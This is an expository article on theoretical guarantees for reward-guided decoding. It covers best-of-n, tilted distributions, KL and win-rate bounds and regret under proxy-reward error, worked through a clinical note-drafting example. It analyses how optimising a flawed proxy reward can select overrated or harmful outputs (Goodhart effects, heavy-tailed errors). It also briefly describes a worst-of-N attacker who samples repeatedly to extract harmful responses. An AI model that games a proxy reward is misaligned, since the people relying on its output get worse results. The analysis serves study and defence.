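# Theoretical guarantees for reward-guided decoding: what the bounds promise, what they assume and how they compare with experiments

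## What reward-guided decoding is and what a guarantee about it says

Reward-guided decoding is a family of methods that use a separate scoring function to improve a language model's responses as they are generated, without changing the model's weights. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and builds a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Reward-guided decoding changes only the procedure that draws a response from the model. Developers usually improve responses through further training instead, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the weights toward answers that people prefer. Researchers also call reward-guided decoding test-time alignment or inference-time alignment, the term in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026).

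Several groups have proved theorems about how well such methods work. The theorems bound different quantities under different assumptions, so two of them can appear to contradict each other when they don't.

### The reference model and the two rewards

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft the note for a patient's file after a visit. The unmodified model is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The clinic cares about the true reward $r^*(x,y)$, the score a physician would give a draft $y$ after checking it against the record of the visit $x$. Physicians cannot review every candidate draft, so *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical notes as an example of a task whose true reward is too expensive to query at scale. The clinic therefore scores drafts with a cheaper substitute, the proxy reward $\hat r(x,y)$. This might come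 from a second language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model trained on pairs of responses in which a person marked the better one.

The true reward is partly a simplifying assumption. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) questions whether a numerical true reward exists at all, beyond the ranking it induces, if people only ever supply comparisons.

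Proxy rewards differ from true quality in fairly systematic ways. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard benchmark. The models' accuracy in ranking correct answers above incorrect ones fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty. Length also distorted the scores. The oldest model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, penalised length enough to rank short wrong answers above long correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the original length bias to preference data in which annotators disproportionately chose the longer responses. In the clinic, a draft that states a doubtful diagnosis as certain could therefore outscore one that rightly flags the doubt.

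### Three ways to use a score

Best-of-$n$, the simplest method, samples $n$ complete responses from the reference model, scores each with the proxy reward and returns the one with the highest score. In a large-scale example from Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using a learned scoring model and compute equivalent to 256 independent samples.

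Token-by-token guidance intervenes earlier and needs a value function, which scores a partial response by the expected reward of its completions. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train such a function. At each step, they multiply the reference model's probability for every candidate token by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the value of the response so far with that token added and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering.

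Search over partial responses is intermediate between the two. In the blockwise method of Mudgal and colleagues, the decoder samples $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats until the response is complete. Beam search keeps several partial responses at once instead of one. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) groups beam search with other methods that explore a branching tree of continuations.

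### The objective and its exact solution

A policy is any rule that turns a prompt into a distribution over responses, so a reference model together with a decoder is a policy. The obvious goal is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward, but as Korbak and colleagues point out, that policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response (or on several, if they tie). This happens even when the reward is flawless.

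The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. The charge is the KL divergence, the expected log ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a policy makes every response that it ever returns exactly twice as likely as the reference model does, its divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. A small divergence is desirable because, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, put it, the policy then largely preserves the capabilities of the reference model. The objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, with $\beta>0$ as the price of each nat:

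$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Its solution is the tilted distribution, the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

The proof is short, and it yields more than the solution. Take the KL divergence of an arbitrary policy $\pi$ from $\pi_\beta$, substitute the formula for $\pi_\beta$, and multiply by $\beta$:

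$$\begin{aligned}\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)&=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log Z(x)\right]\\&=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\beta\log Z(x)\\&=\beta\log Z(x)-J_\beta(\pi).\end{aligned}$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So $J_\beta$ is at most $\beta\log Z(x)$, and only $\pi_\beta$ reaches that maximum. Hence

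$$J_\beta(\pi_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

This is the shortfall identity, and it is exact. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, conclude from it that doing well on the objective is equivalent to sampling approximately from the tilted distribution. The standard Pinsker inequality bounds the approximation error. If the shortfall is $\delta$, the policy's probability for any set of responses differs from the tilted distribution's by at most $\sqrt{\delta/(2\beta)}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.002$, that is at most ten percentage points. Some errors add more to the shortfall than others, because the KL divergence averages over the policy's own output. Producing responses that are very rare under the tilted distribution can add a lot. But a policy that samples correctly from half of the tilted distribution's probability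 and never produces the other responses has a shortfall of only $0.69\beta$.

Suppose the reference model has two possible responses, a good note (reward 1) with probability 0.1 and a bad one (reward 0) with probability 0.9, and let $\beta=0.5$. The tilted distribution produces the good note 45% of the time and scores 0.247 on the objective, while the reference model scores 0.1. A policy that always returns the good note scores $1-0.5\log 10$, about $-0.15$, which is worse than the reference model. Near-optimality on this objective therefore means coming close to the best balance between expected reward and KL divergence for the given $\beta$, which is different from high quality. Varying $\beta$ changes that balance, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that the resulting tilted distributions achieve the best possible trade-off between the two quantities.

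Sampling from the tilted distribution is hard because $Z(x)$ averages over every possible response, and the number of responses grows exponentially with length. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two failures, choosing the wrong target distribution and sampling badly from the right one. The shortfall identity measures the second failure for whatever reward $r$ the objective contains, so if $r$ is the proxy reward, a decoder can have zero shortfall and still produce terrible notes.

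*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) makes the first failure precise as well. Let $\hat\pi$ be the distribution tilted by the proxy reward, and let the objective contain the true reward. The paper's identity for the shortfall of $\hat\pi$ is then

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\left[e^{(r^*-\hat r)/\beta}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\left[\hat r-r^*\right].$$

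A proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere does no harm, because the two terms cancel. Both averages are taken over the tilted decoder's responses, so the proxy's accuracy on ordinary output from the reference model may not matter.

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simplified case of this kind. Good outputs have true reward 0 and bad ones $-1$, but the proxy gives the bad ones a positive score. If that score is 1 and one in a thousand of the reference model's outputs is bad, the proxy's mean squared error on those thousand outputs is only 0.004. Yet exact sampling from the proxy's tilted distribution at $\beta=0.1$ returns a bad output about 96% of the time, because the tilt multiplies the relative weight of each bad output by $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000.

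### Comparator policies and regret

Many theorems drop the KL charge and bound expected true reward directly. They need something to measure the decoder against, since the best conceivable response may be one that the reference model would essentially never write. That yardstick is the comparator policy $\pi^*$, a hypothetical better model. For the clinic it could be a model that drafts notes the way its most careful physician would. The decoder's regret, or suboptimality gap, is the difference in expected true reward:

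$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[r^*(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}[r^*(x,y)],$$

where $\hat\pi$ now stands for any decoder's output distribution. This is the definition in Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. (Papers often write $\pi^*$ for the tilted distribution as well, which is a common source of confusion.) Nobody has to be able to build the comparator; it appears only in the analysis.

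Regret and shortfall can rank policies in opposite orders. In the two-response example, always returning the good note maximizes expected reward, so it has the lowest possible regret against any comparator. But its shortfall on the objective is 0.40, compared with 0.15 for the reference model.

### Four questions to ask of a theorem

A guarantee may bound the true reward, the proxy reward or a win rate, which is the probability that one model's response is preferred to another's. Some theorems bound no reward at all. Beirami and colleagues bound how far best-of-$n$ can move from the reference model by a function of $n$ alone, so their limit is the same however good the score is. The form of the objective also matters. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their decoder is optimal for an objective applied at each token, which they distinguish from the whole-response objective used in RLHF.

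A small regret against a mediocre comparator is easy to achieve and not worth much. If the comparator is excellent, the bound usually depends on coverage, which is how much probability the reference model gives to the comparator's responses. A win rate also requires an opponent, which may not be the comparator. In Sriraman and Block's main setting, the opponent is the reference model, and regret is the comparator's win rate against it minus the decoder's win rate.

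Guarantees differ in how they measure error in the proxy reward or value function. Huang and colleagues use the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward, averaged over the reference model's responses. Sriraman and Block object that multiplying the proxy by ten changes this error but never changes which response best-of-$n$ selects. They instead measure how often proxy and true reward disagree about which of two responses is better. For value functions, Rohatgi and colleagues consider an estimate that stays within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value for every partial response, which is a much stricter requirement than a small average error.

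Whether best-of-$n$ is optimal depends on how performance and error are measured. Huang and colleagues prove that it is suboptimal in general, even with the ideal $n$, under expected true reward and squared error. Sriraman and Block prove that a well-chosen $n$ makes it optimal under win rate and pairwise error. Both results are correct, so a practitioner has to decide which pair of measures is closer to the task at hand.

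Sampling effort is usually measured by the number of responses the decoder draws from the reference model and scores for one prompt. This count omits things a user would notice, such as the delay while all $n$ responses finish. It also omits the work of training the scorer, and Rohatgi and colleagues remark that the benefits of guided decoding are far from apparent once one includes the work needed to learn a good one.

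Even with clear answers to all four questions, the numbers need caution because most bounds leave constants unspecified. Theorists write $f\lesssim g$ when $f$ is at most some fixed multiple of $g$, and they rarely work out the multiple. For example, one theorem of Huang and colleagues requires the number of samples $n$ to be at least $c\cdot C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, where $C$ is a coverage coefficient, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\varepsilon$ is the root mean squared error of the proxy, and $c$ is a "sufficiently large constant". For $C=16$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the minimum is 37 samples if $c$ is 1 and about 740 if $c$ is 20.

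Regret bounds have the same problem. At those values, the best guarantee in the paper is a constant times 0.4, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This is informative if the constant is 1, but a constant of 3 would put the bound at 1.2, above the largest possible regret. The paper's impossibility result has an explicit constant of one quarter, so at the same values every selection rule has some case in which its regret is at least 0.1. When the constant isn't given, putting numbers into a bound gives only an order of magnitude, and how the bound grows with $n$, the proxy's error or the response length is more informative than its value at any one point.

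## How far best-of-n moves from the reference model

On any prompt, the KL divergence of best-of-$n$'s output distribution from the reference model is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$ nats. This bound has no unspecified constant and covers only the distance from the reference model.

### The largest of n uniform draws

Suppose that no two responses to a prompt have the same score. Line up all the possible responses along the interval from 0 to 1 in order of increasing score, and give each one a segment as long as its probability under the reference model. Sampling a response is then the same as drawing a uniform random number and returning the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-$n$ amounts to drawing $n$ such numbers and keeping the largest, which falls below $t$ with probability $t^n$. So if the segment of response $y$ runs from $a$ to $b$, as Beirami and colleagues show, best-of-$n$ returns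 it with probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=b^n-a^n,\qquad\text{where } b-a=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

For example, take three responses with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. Best-of-4 returns them with probabilities 0.008, 0.648 and 0.344.

A cruder limit holds for any rule that picks one of $n$ draws, including best-of-$n$. Such a rule can return $y$ only if $y$ is among the draws, which has probability at most $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. No response therefore becomes more than $n$ times as likely as under the reference model, and the KL divergence from that model is at most $\log n$.

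The sharper bound comes from comparing the largest number, which has density $nv^{n-1}$, with a single uniform draw, which has density 1:

$$\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log\left(nv^{n-1}\right)dv=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is the divergence between the underlying numbers. A user sees only the response, so all the numbers in one segment count as a single outcome, and merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues cite six earlier papers that treated the formula as the exact divergence, and prove that it is only an upper bound. Their proof assumes distinct scores and finitely many possible responses. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) drops both assumptions and instead requires that best-of-$n$ keep the reference model's relative proportions among responses with equal scores.

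### When the formula is accurate

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the possible error with a model that has two equally likely responses, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Best-of-$n$ returns the bad response only if all $n$ draws are bad, so with probability $2^{-n}$. Its divergence is

$$\log 2-h(2^{-n}),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. The decoder can at most return the good response every time, and that only doubles its probability. Meanwhile the formula gives 1.84 nats at $n=16$ and 5.91 at $n=1000$, and keeps growing. More generally, if the top-scoring response has probability $\varepsilon$ under the reference model, the divergence levels off at $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ once $n$ is far above $1/\varepsilon$.

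The formula is nearly exact when the $n$ draws are unlikely to contain duplicates. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two independent draws are identical. For $n=16$ the multiplier is 480, so the error is below 0.01 nats if that probability is below 1 in 48,000. A page-long clinical note probably meets this condition, but a one-word answer doesn't. On hand-picked prompts with Gemma 9B, a small Google model, the researchers found that the formula was loose at about 20 samples for questions like "What is the capital of France?"

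For a closer figure, they propose an estimator that needs only $\varepsilon$, now the reference model's probability of the response that best-of-$n$ actually returned. It treats that response as the top-scoring one and the rest of the interval as continuous:

$$\begin{aligned}d_n(\varepsilon)={}&(1-\varepsilon)^n\left(\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\right)\\&+\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.\end{aligned}$$

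In the two-response example with $n=4$, the true divergence is 0.46 nats, the estimate is 0.50 and the formula gives 0.64. The estimate never exceeds the formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials. A single estimate can be far off when a rare, high-scoring response may or may not be among the draws.

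Because the formula overstates the divergence, published curves of reward against divergence that rely on it are, if anything, unfair to best-of-$n$.

### Win rate, and sampling until a threshold

The win rate of best-of-$n$ against the reference model follows from symmetry. Suppose we draw $n+1$ responses from the reference model, give $n$ of them to best-of-$n$ and keep the last as the reference model's response. Without ties, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so best-of-$n$ wins with probability $n/(n+1)$. Ties can only lower the win rate, by at most $(n-1)/2$ times the probability that two draws coincide. The upper bound is therefore 94.1% for $n=16$ and 99.9% for $n=1000$. In the two-response example, the win rate never exceeds 75%, because the reference model also produces the good response half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

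The win rate in this theorem is computed with the same score used to select the draft. If that score is a proxy, physicians could still prefer the reference model's drafts despite a 94.1% win rate.

An alternative called rewind-and-repeat samples responses one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a fraction $w$ of the reference model's responses reach the threshold, the method needs $1/w$ draws on average. It never returns the other responses, so each passing response becomes $1/w$ times as likely as under the reference model. Beirami and colleagues derive a divergence of exactly $\log(1/w)$ and, if no two responses have the same score, a win rate of $1-w/2$.

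With $w=1/16$, rewind-and-repeat averages as many draws as best-of-16, with a win rate of 96.9% and a divergence of 2.77 nats. A looser threshold that keeps the divergence at 1.84 nats needs 6.3 draws on average but lowers the win rate to 92.0%. Rewind-and-repeat therefore has a higher win rate than best-of-$n$ at the same average number of draws, but a lower one at the same divergence. Since neither method changes the weights, a developer who cares mainly about compute may reasonably prefer the threshold, provided the number of draws is capped for prompts where almost nothing passes.

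The divergence of rewind-and-repeat also has an unbiased estimator that requires no probabilities. If the $M$-th draw is the first to pass, the estimate is $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{M-1}$, or zero when $M=1$. For example, a response accepted on the fifth draw gives an estimate of 2.08 nats.

### How much reward a given divergence allows

Mroueh bounds the gain in expected reward for any policy, however a developer obtains it. The premise is that the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference model, which roughly means that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution. Formally, with $\mu$ as the reference model's mean reward, some $\sigma$ must satisfy

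$$\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{(r-\mu)/\beta}\right]\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\qquad\text{for every }\beta\neq0.$$

The result follows from the fact that $J_\beta(\pi)$ never exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting $\mu$ from both sides and applying the premise gives, for every $\beta>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mu\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

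The best choice of $\beta$ turns the right-hand side into $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. For best-of-$n$, the KL formula then limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2(\log n-(n-1)/n)}$.

This is a ceiling, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. It explains why returns diminish, since doubling the ceiling for best-of-16 takes about 4,200 samples. For a reward between 0 and 1, the premise always holds with $\sigma=1/2$, but at that value the ceiling exceeds 1, the largest possible improvement, from $n=20$ onwards. For those $n$, the ceiling is informative only if the scores cluster tightly enough to justify a smaller $\sigma$.

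The table gives the limits for several values of $n$. The fourth column uses another of Mroueh's bounds, this one on total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of responses. The last column gives the actual gain when scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

| $n$ | KL divergence, at most | Win rate by the selecting score, at most | Change in any set's probability, at most | Reward gain, at most | Gain with normal scores |
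|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80.0% | 47 points | $1.13\sigma$ | $1.03\sigma$ |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94.1% | 78 points | $1.92\sigma$ | $1.77\sigma$ |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 99.0% | 95 points | $2.69\sigma$ | $2.51\sigma$ |
| 1000 | 5.91 nats | 99.9% | 99 points | $3.44\sigma$ | $3.24\sigma$ |

Mroueh also extends the reward bound to true reward. If the proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward on every response, the upper bound on the true gain rises by at most $2\varepsilon$ times the total variation bound, or $1.56\varepsilon$ for $n=16$. An error bound on every response is a strong assumption for a learned score, and the result is still only an upper bound on the gain, so limiting the loss in true reward requires a regret bound.

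### Is the trade-off close to optimal?

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that bounds on divergence and reward growth don't show how close best-of-$n$ comes to the tilted distribution, which has the highest expected reward for its divergence. When scores are normally distributed, the tilted distribution reaches Mroueh's ceiling exactly, so best-of-16 achieves about 92% of the largest possible gain at its divergence, and best-of-1000 about 94%.

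The gap is even smaller when measured by win rate. Suppose every response is very improbable, so that the uniform number $u$ is the fraction of the reference model's responses that a given response beats. The win rate is then the average of $u$, and the optimal policy has density proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$. At the same divergence as best-of-16, the optimal policy has a win rate of 94.13%, compared with 94.12% for best-of-16. For $n=2$ the figures are 67.6% and 66.7%. Beirami and colleagues credit Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch's *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) with the general finding that this gap is small when every response is very improbable.

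Best-of-$n$ is exactly optimal for one kind of reward. Its density $nu^{n-1}$ equals $n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}$, which is the tilted distribution for the reward $\log u$ with $\beta=1/(n-1)$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that when scores are distinct, the best-of-$n$ and tilted distributions coincide only for rewards of this form, up to shifting and rescaling. Such scores have a maximum and fall below it by exponentially distributed amounts. A learned reward model need not produce scores like this, so best-of-$n$ normally falls somewhat short of optimal.

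Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that the loss per token becomes negligible as responses get longer. They assume that the model draws every token independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum of per-token scores. They set $n=e^{m\delta}$, where $m$ is the response length and $\delta$ is a fixed divergence per token. They prove that best-of-$n$ and the tilted distribution earn the same average reward per token in the limit, so by the shortfall identity the KL divergence between the two, divided by $m$, goes to zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models whose next token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring positions.

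These theorems require far more samples than are ordinarily used. With $\delta=0.1$, a 100-token response requires about 22,000 samples and a 500-token response about $5\times10^{21}$. The theorems also allow the total divergence between the two distributions to keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the response length. Mroueh has a bound for finite $n$ and bounded rewards, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially in the reward range divided by $\beta$. For rewards spread uniformly between $-1$ and 1, the bound is almost 900 nats at $n=2$ and gets worse as $n$ increases.

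The better evidence for practical $n$ is numerical. Yang and colleagues generated random models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outputs, and the divergence of best-of-$n$ from the optimum stayed below 0.01 nats for every $n$ up to 1,000. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, tested actual language models. They first derive an exact expression for the largest possible gain, with no assumption about tails:

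$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\right].$$

They then estimated the optimal curve for a summarisation task and a safety task by reweighting 10,000 reference responses per prompt. Best-of-$n$ lay on or near the curve throughout, while three common training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well below it. At the high-divergence end, where best-of-$n$ needed almost 10,000 samples, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate can't exceed the highest score among the 10,000 responses, and best-of-10,000 returns the response with exactly that score. The experiment also doesn't test true quality, because the curve shows the same reward that was used to select the responses.

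### A random score satisfies the same bounds

The KL and win-rate derivations don't depend on what the score measures. If the clinic gave every possible draft a random number, fixed in advance, and selected the draft with the highest number, best-of-16 would still stay within 1.84 nats of the reference model and win about 94% of comparisons by its own ranking. But averaged over all the random rankings the clinic might have chosen, the notes would be no better than the reference model's, provided duplicate draws are rare.

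Both bounds also hold for a score that ranks the drafts exactly backwards. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this case worst-of-$N$ and use it to model an attacker who samples repeatedly and keeps the most harmful response. If 1% of the reference model's responses are harmful, worst-of-16 returns a harmful one 14.9% of the time.

### The heavy-tail objection

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this can happen to a proxy reward even when the KL divergence is small, if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. They write the proxy reward as true reward plus error. If the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have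 an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, those policies are barely better than the reference model in true reward.

The construction makes extreme scores more frequent but still rare. Suppose the proxy exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$ for every $t\ge1$, so its mean is 2. Scores above 10,000 occur once in a hundred million responses from the reference model. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses, and otherwise matches the reference model, has a mean score of about 22. Its divergence is only 0.01 nats, because it so rarely differs from the reference model. Mroueh's ceiling doesn't apply here, since heavy tails violate its sub-Gaussian premise. They also make $Z(x)$ infinite for every $\beta$, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

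Best-of-$n$ cannot carry out this construction. The policy above makes extreme responses 100,000 times as likely, while best-of-16 can make them at most 16 times as likely. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that their low-divergence policies are one family among many high-scoring ones, so a training method won't necessarily find them either.

Selection can still fail to raise true reward when the proxy's errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues also analyse keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which gives the same distribution as rewind-and-repeat. If the errors are independent of true reward and have sufficiently heavier tails, expected true reward falls back to the reference model's average as the threshold rises, because huge errors account for nearly all the scores above it. Best-of-$n$ should behave similarly at very large $n$, since its winner almost always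 exceeds a high threshold.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe under a KL penalty. This doesn't help best-of-$n$, because mapping the scores into a bounded range with an increasing function leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-$n$ returns the same response.

Whether real errors are heavy-tailed matters more, and the available evidence suggests they weren't in the models tested. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama 7B chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring strings. Using the best one in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the reference model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The reward models were small and dated from 2024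 or earlier, the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

Light tails aren't sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises expected true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit. Without independence, this result can fail. In one of their counterexamples, the proxy is unbiased at every level of true reward but noisy only for responses of ordinary quality. Most responses with very high scores are then ordinary ones with large positive errors, so true reward stays bounded. Since real proxies have systematic biases, dependence between errors and true reward is probably a more serious problem than heavy tails for current reward models.

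### Does a small divergence preserve capabilities?

Balashankar and colleagues argue that the KL penalty lets a model retain its core capabilities while it learns a new task, and they prove a version of this for log-linear models, a simple class in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Their argument applies to training, but best-of-$n$ does not change the model's weights, so using it on clinical notes cannot damage the model's ability to write code.

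Best-of-n can, however, remove good properties from the notes. Suppose 90% of the reference model's drafts correctly flag an uncertain diagnosis, and the proxy ranks all of these below the drafts that don't. Best-of-16 returns a flagged draft only when all 16 draws are flagged, which happens 18.5% of the time, yet the divergence is still below 1.84 nats. A small divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a common property stays common if the score penalises it.

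For rare failures, however, the limit on how much likelier any response can become is far more useful than the KL bound. If the reference model invents a drug allergy in one note out of 100,000, best-of-16 does so in at most 16 out of 100,000, even with the worst possible score. An arbitrary policy with a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the reference model could do so in about 20% of its notes.

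## How far best-of-n falls short in true reward

The same limit on best-of-$n$'s distance from the reference model holds even when the score is random, so a guarantee about true reward requires an assumption about the proxy's accuracy. Huang and colleagues assume that the proxy is accurate on average over the reference model's responses, and bound the regret in expected true reward. As $n$ grows, their bound first falls because the sample is more likely to include a good response, then rises because it is also more likely to include a bad response that the proxy overrates.

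### The premises of the bound

The decoder can draw independent responses from the reference model and look up the proxy reward of each one. Huang and colleagues call this sample-and-evaluate access. They analyse one prompt at a time, so the formulas below leave out $x$. The true and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and 1.

The proxy's error is its root mean squared difference from the true reward on the reference model's responses:

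$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\right]}.$$

An error of 0.1 could mean that the proxy is off by 0.1 on every clinical note, or that it is exactly right on 99% of notes and off by a full point on the other 1%. The second case is far more dangerous under best-of-$n$.

The bound also depends on the comparator policy $\pi^*$, through the average coverage coefficient

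$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is the factor by which the comparator raises a response's probability relative to the reference model, averaged over the comparator's own responses, so a higher coefficient means poorer coverage. For example, a comparator that draws only from the best tenth of the reference model's notes makes each of those notes ten times as likely, so $C=10$.

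### How selection magnifies a small error

The proxy is accurate on the reference model's responses, but the clinic reads the responses that best-of-$n$ selects. A change of measure connects the two. Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which best-of-$n$ raises the probability of $y$. As the previous section showed, $w(y)$ is never more than $n$. The average error on selected responses is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^{(n)}}|\hat r-r^*|=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[w\,|\hat r-r^*|\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]}\;\varepsilon\le\sqrt n\,\varepsilon.$$

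The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because $w\le n$ and $w$ averages 1 under the reference model, so $w^2$ averages at most $n$. The same argument limits the average error on the comparator's responses to $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$.

A slightly smaller factor than $\sqrt n$ is enough when all scores are distinct. The average of $w^2$ is then at most $\int_0^1(nv^{n-1})^2dv=n^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$. For $n=16$, the error can grow to at most $2.9\varepsilon$, compared with $4\varepsilon$ from the simpler bound.

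Errors of nearly this size can occur. Suppose the proxy is exact except on the 1% of notes it scores highest, each of which it rates 1 although the true reward is 0. Then $\varepsilon=0.1$, and best-of-100 returns one of these notes 63% of the time.

Other error patterns do much less harm. If true reward and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, the selected response's proxy reward exceeds its true reward on average by at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. For $n=1000$ that is $3.2\varepsilon$, while $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$ is almost $32\varepsilon$. The expected true reward also keeps rising with $n$. The theorem's bound must hold for the worst pattern because the theorem makes no assumption about the error beyond its size.

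### The regret bound

To bound the regret, Huang and colleagues compare best-of-$n$ with an imaginary decoder that knows the comparator. This decoder goes through the same $n$ draws and accepts each with probability $\pi^*(y)/(M\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, or with certainty if that ratio exceeds 1. It returns the first response it accepts. The procedure is known as rejection sampling, and it reproduces the comparator with two flaws:

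- It returns too few of the responses that the comparator makes more than $M$ times as likely. These make up at most a fraction $C/M$ of the comparator's output, because the ratio averages $C$ there.
- It may accept none of the draws. Once $M\ge2C$, the probability of this is at most $e^{-n/(2M)}$.

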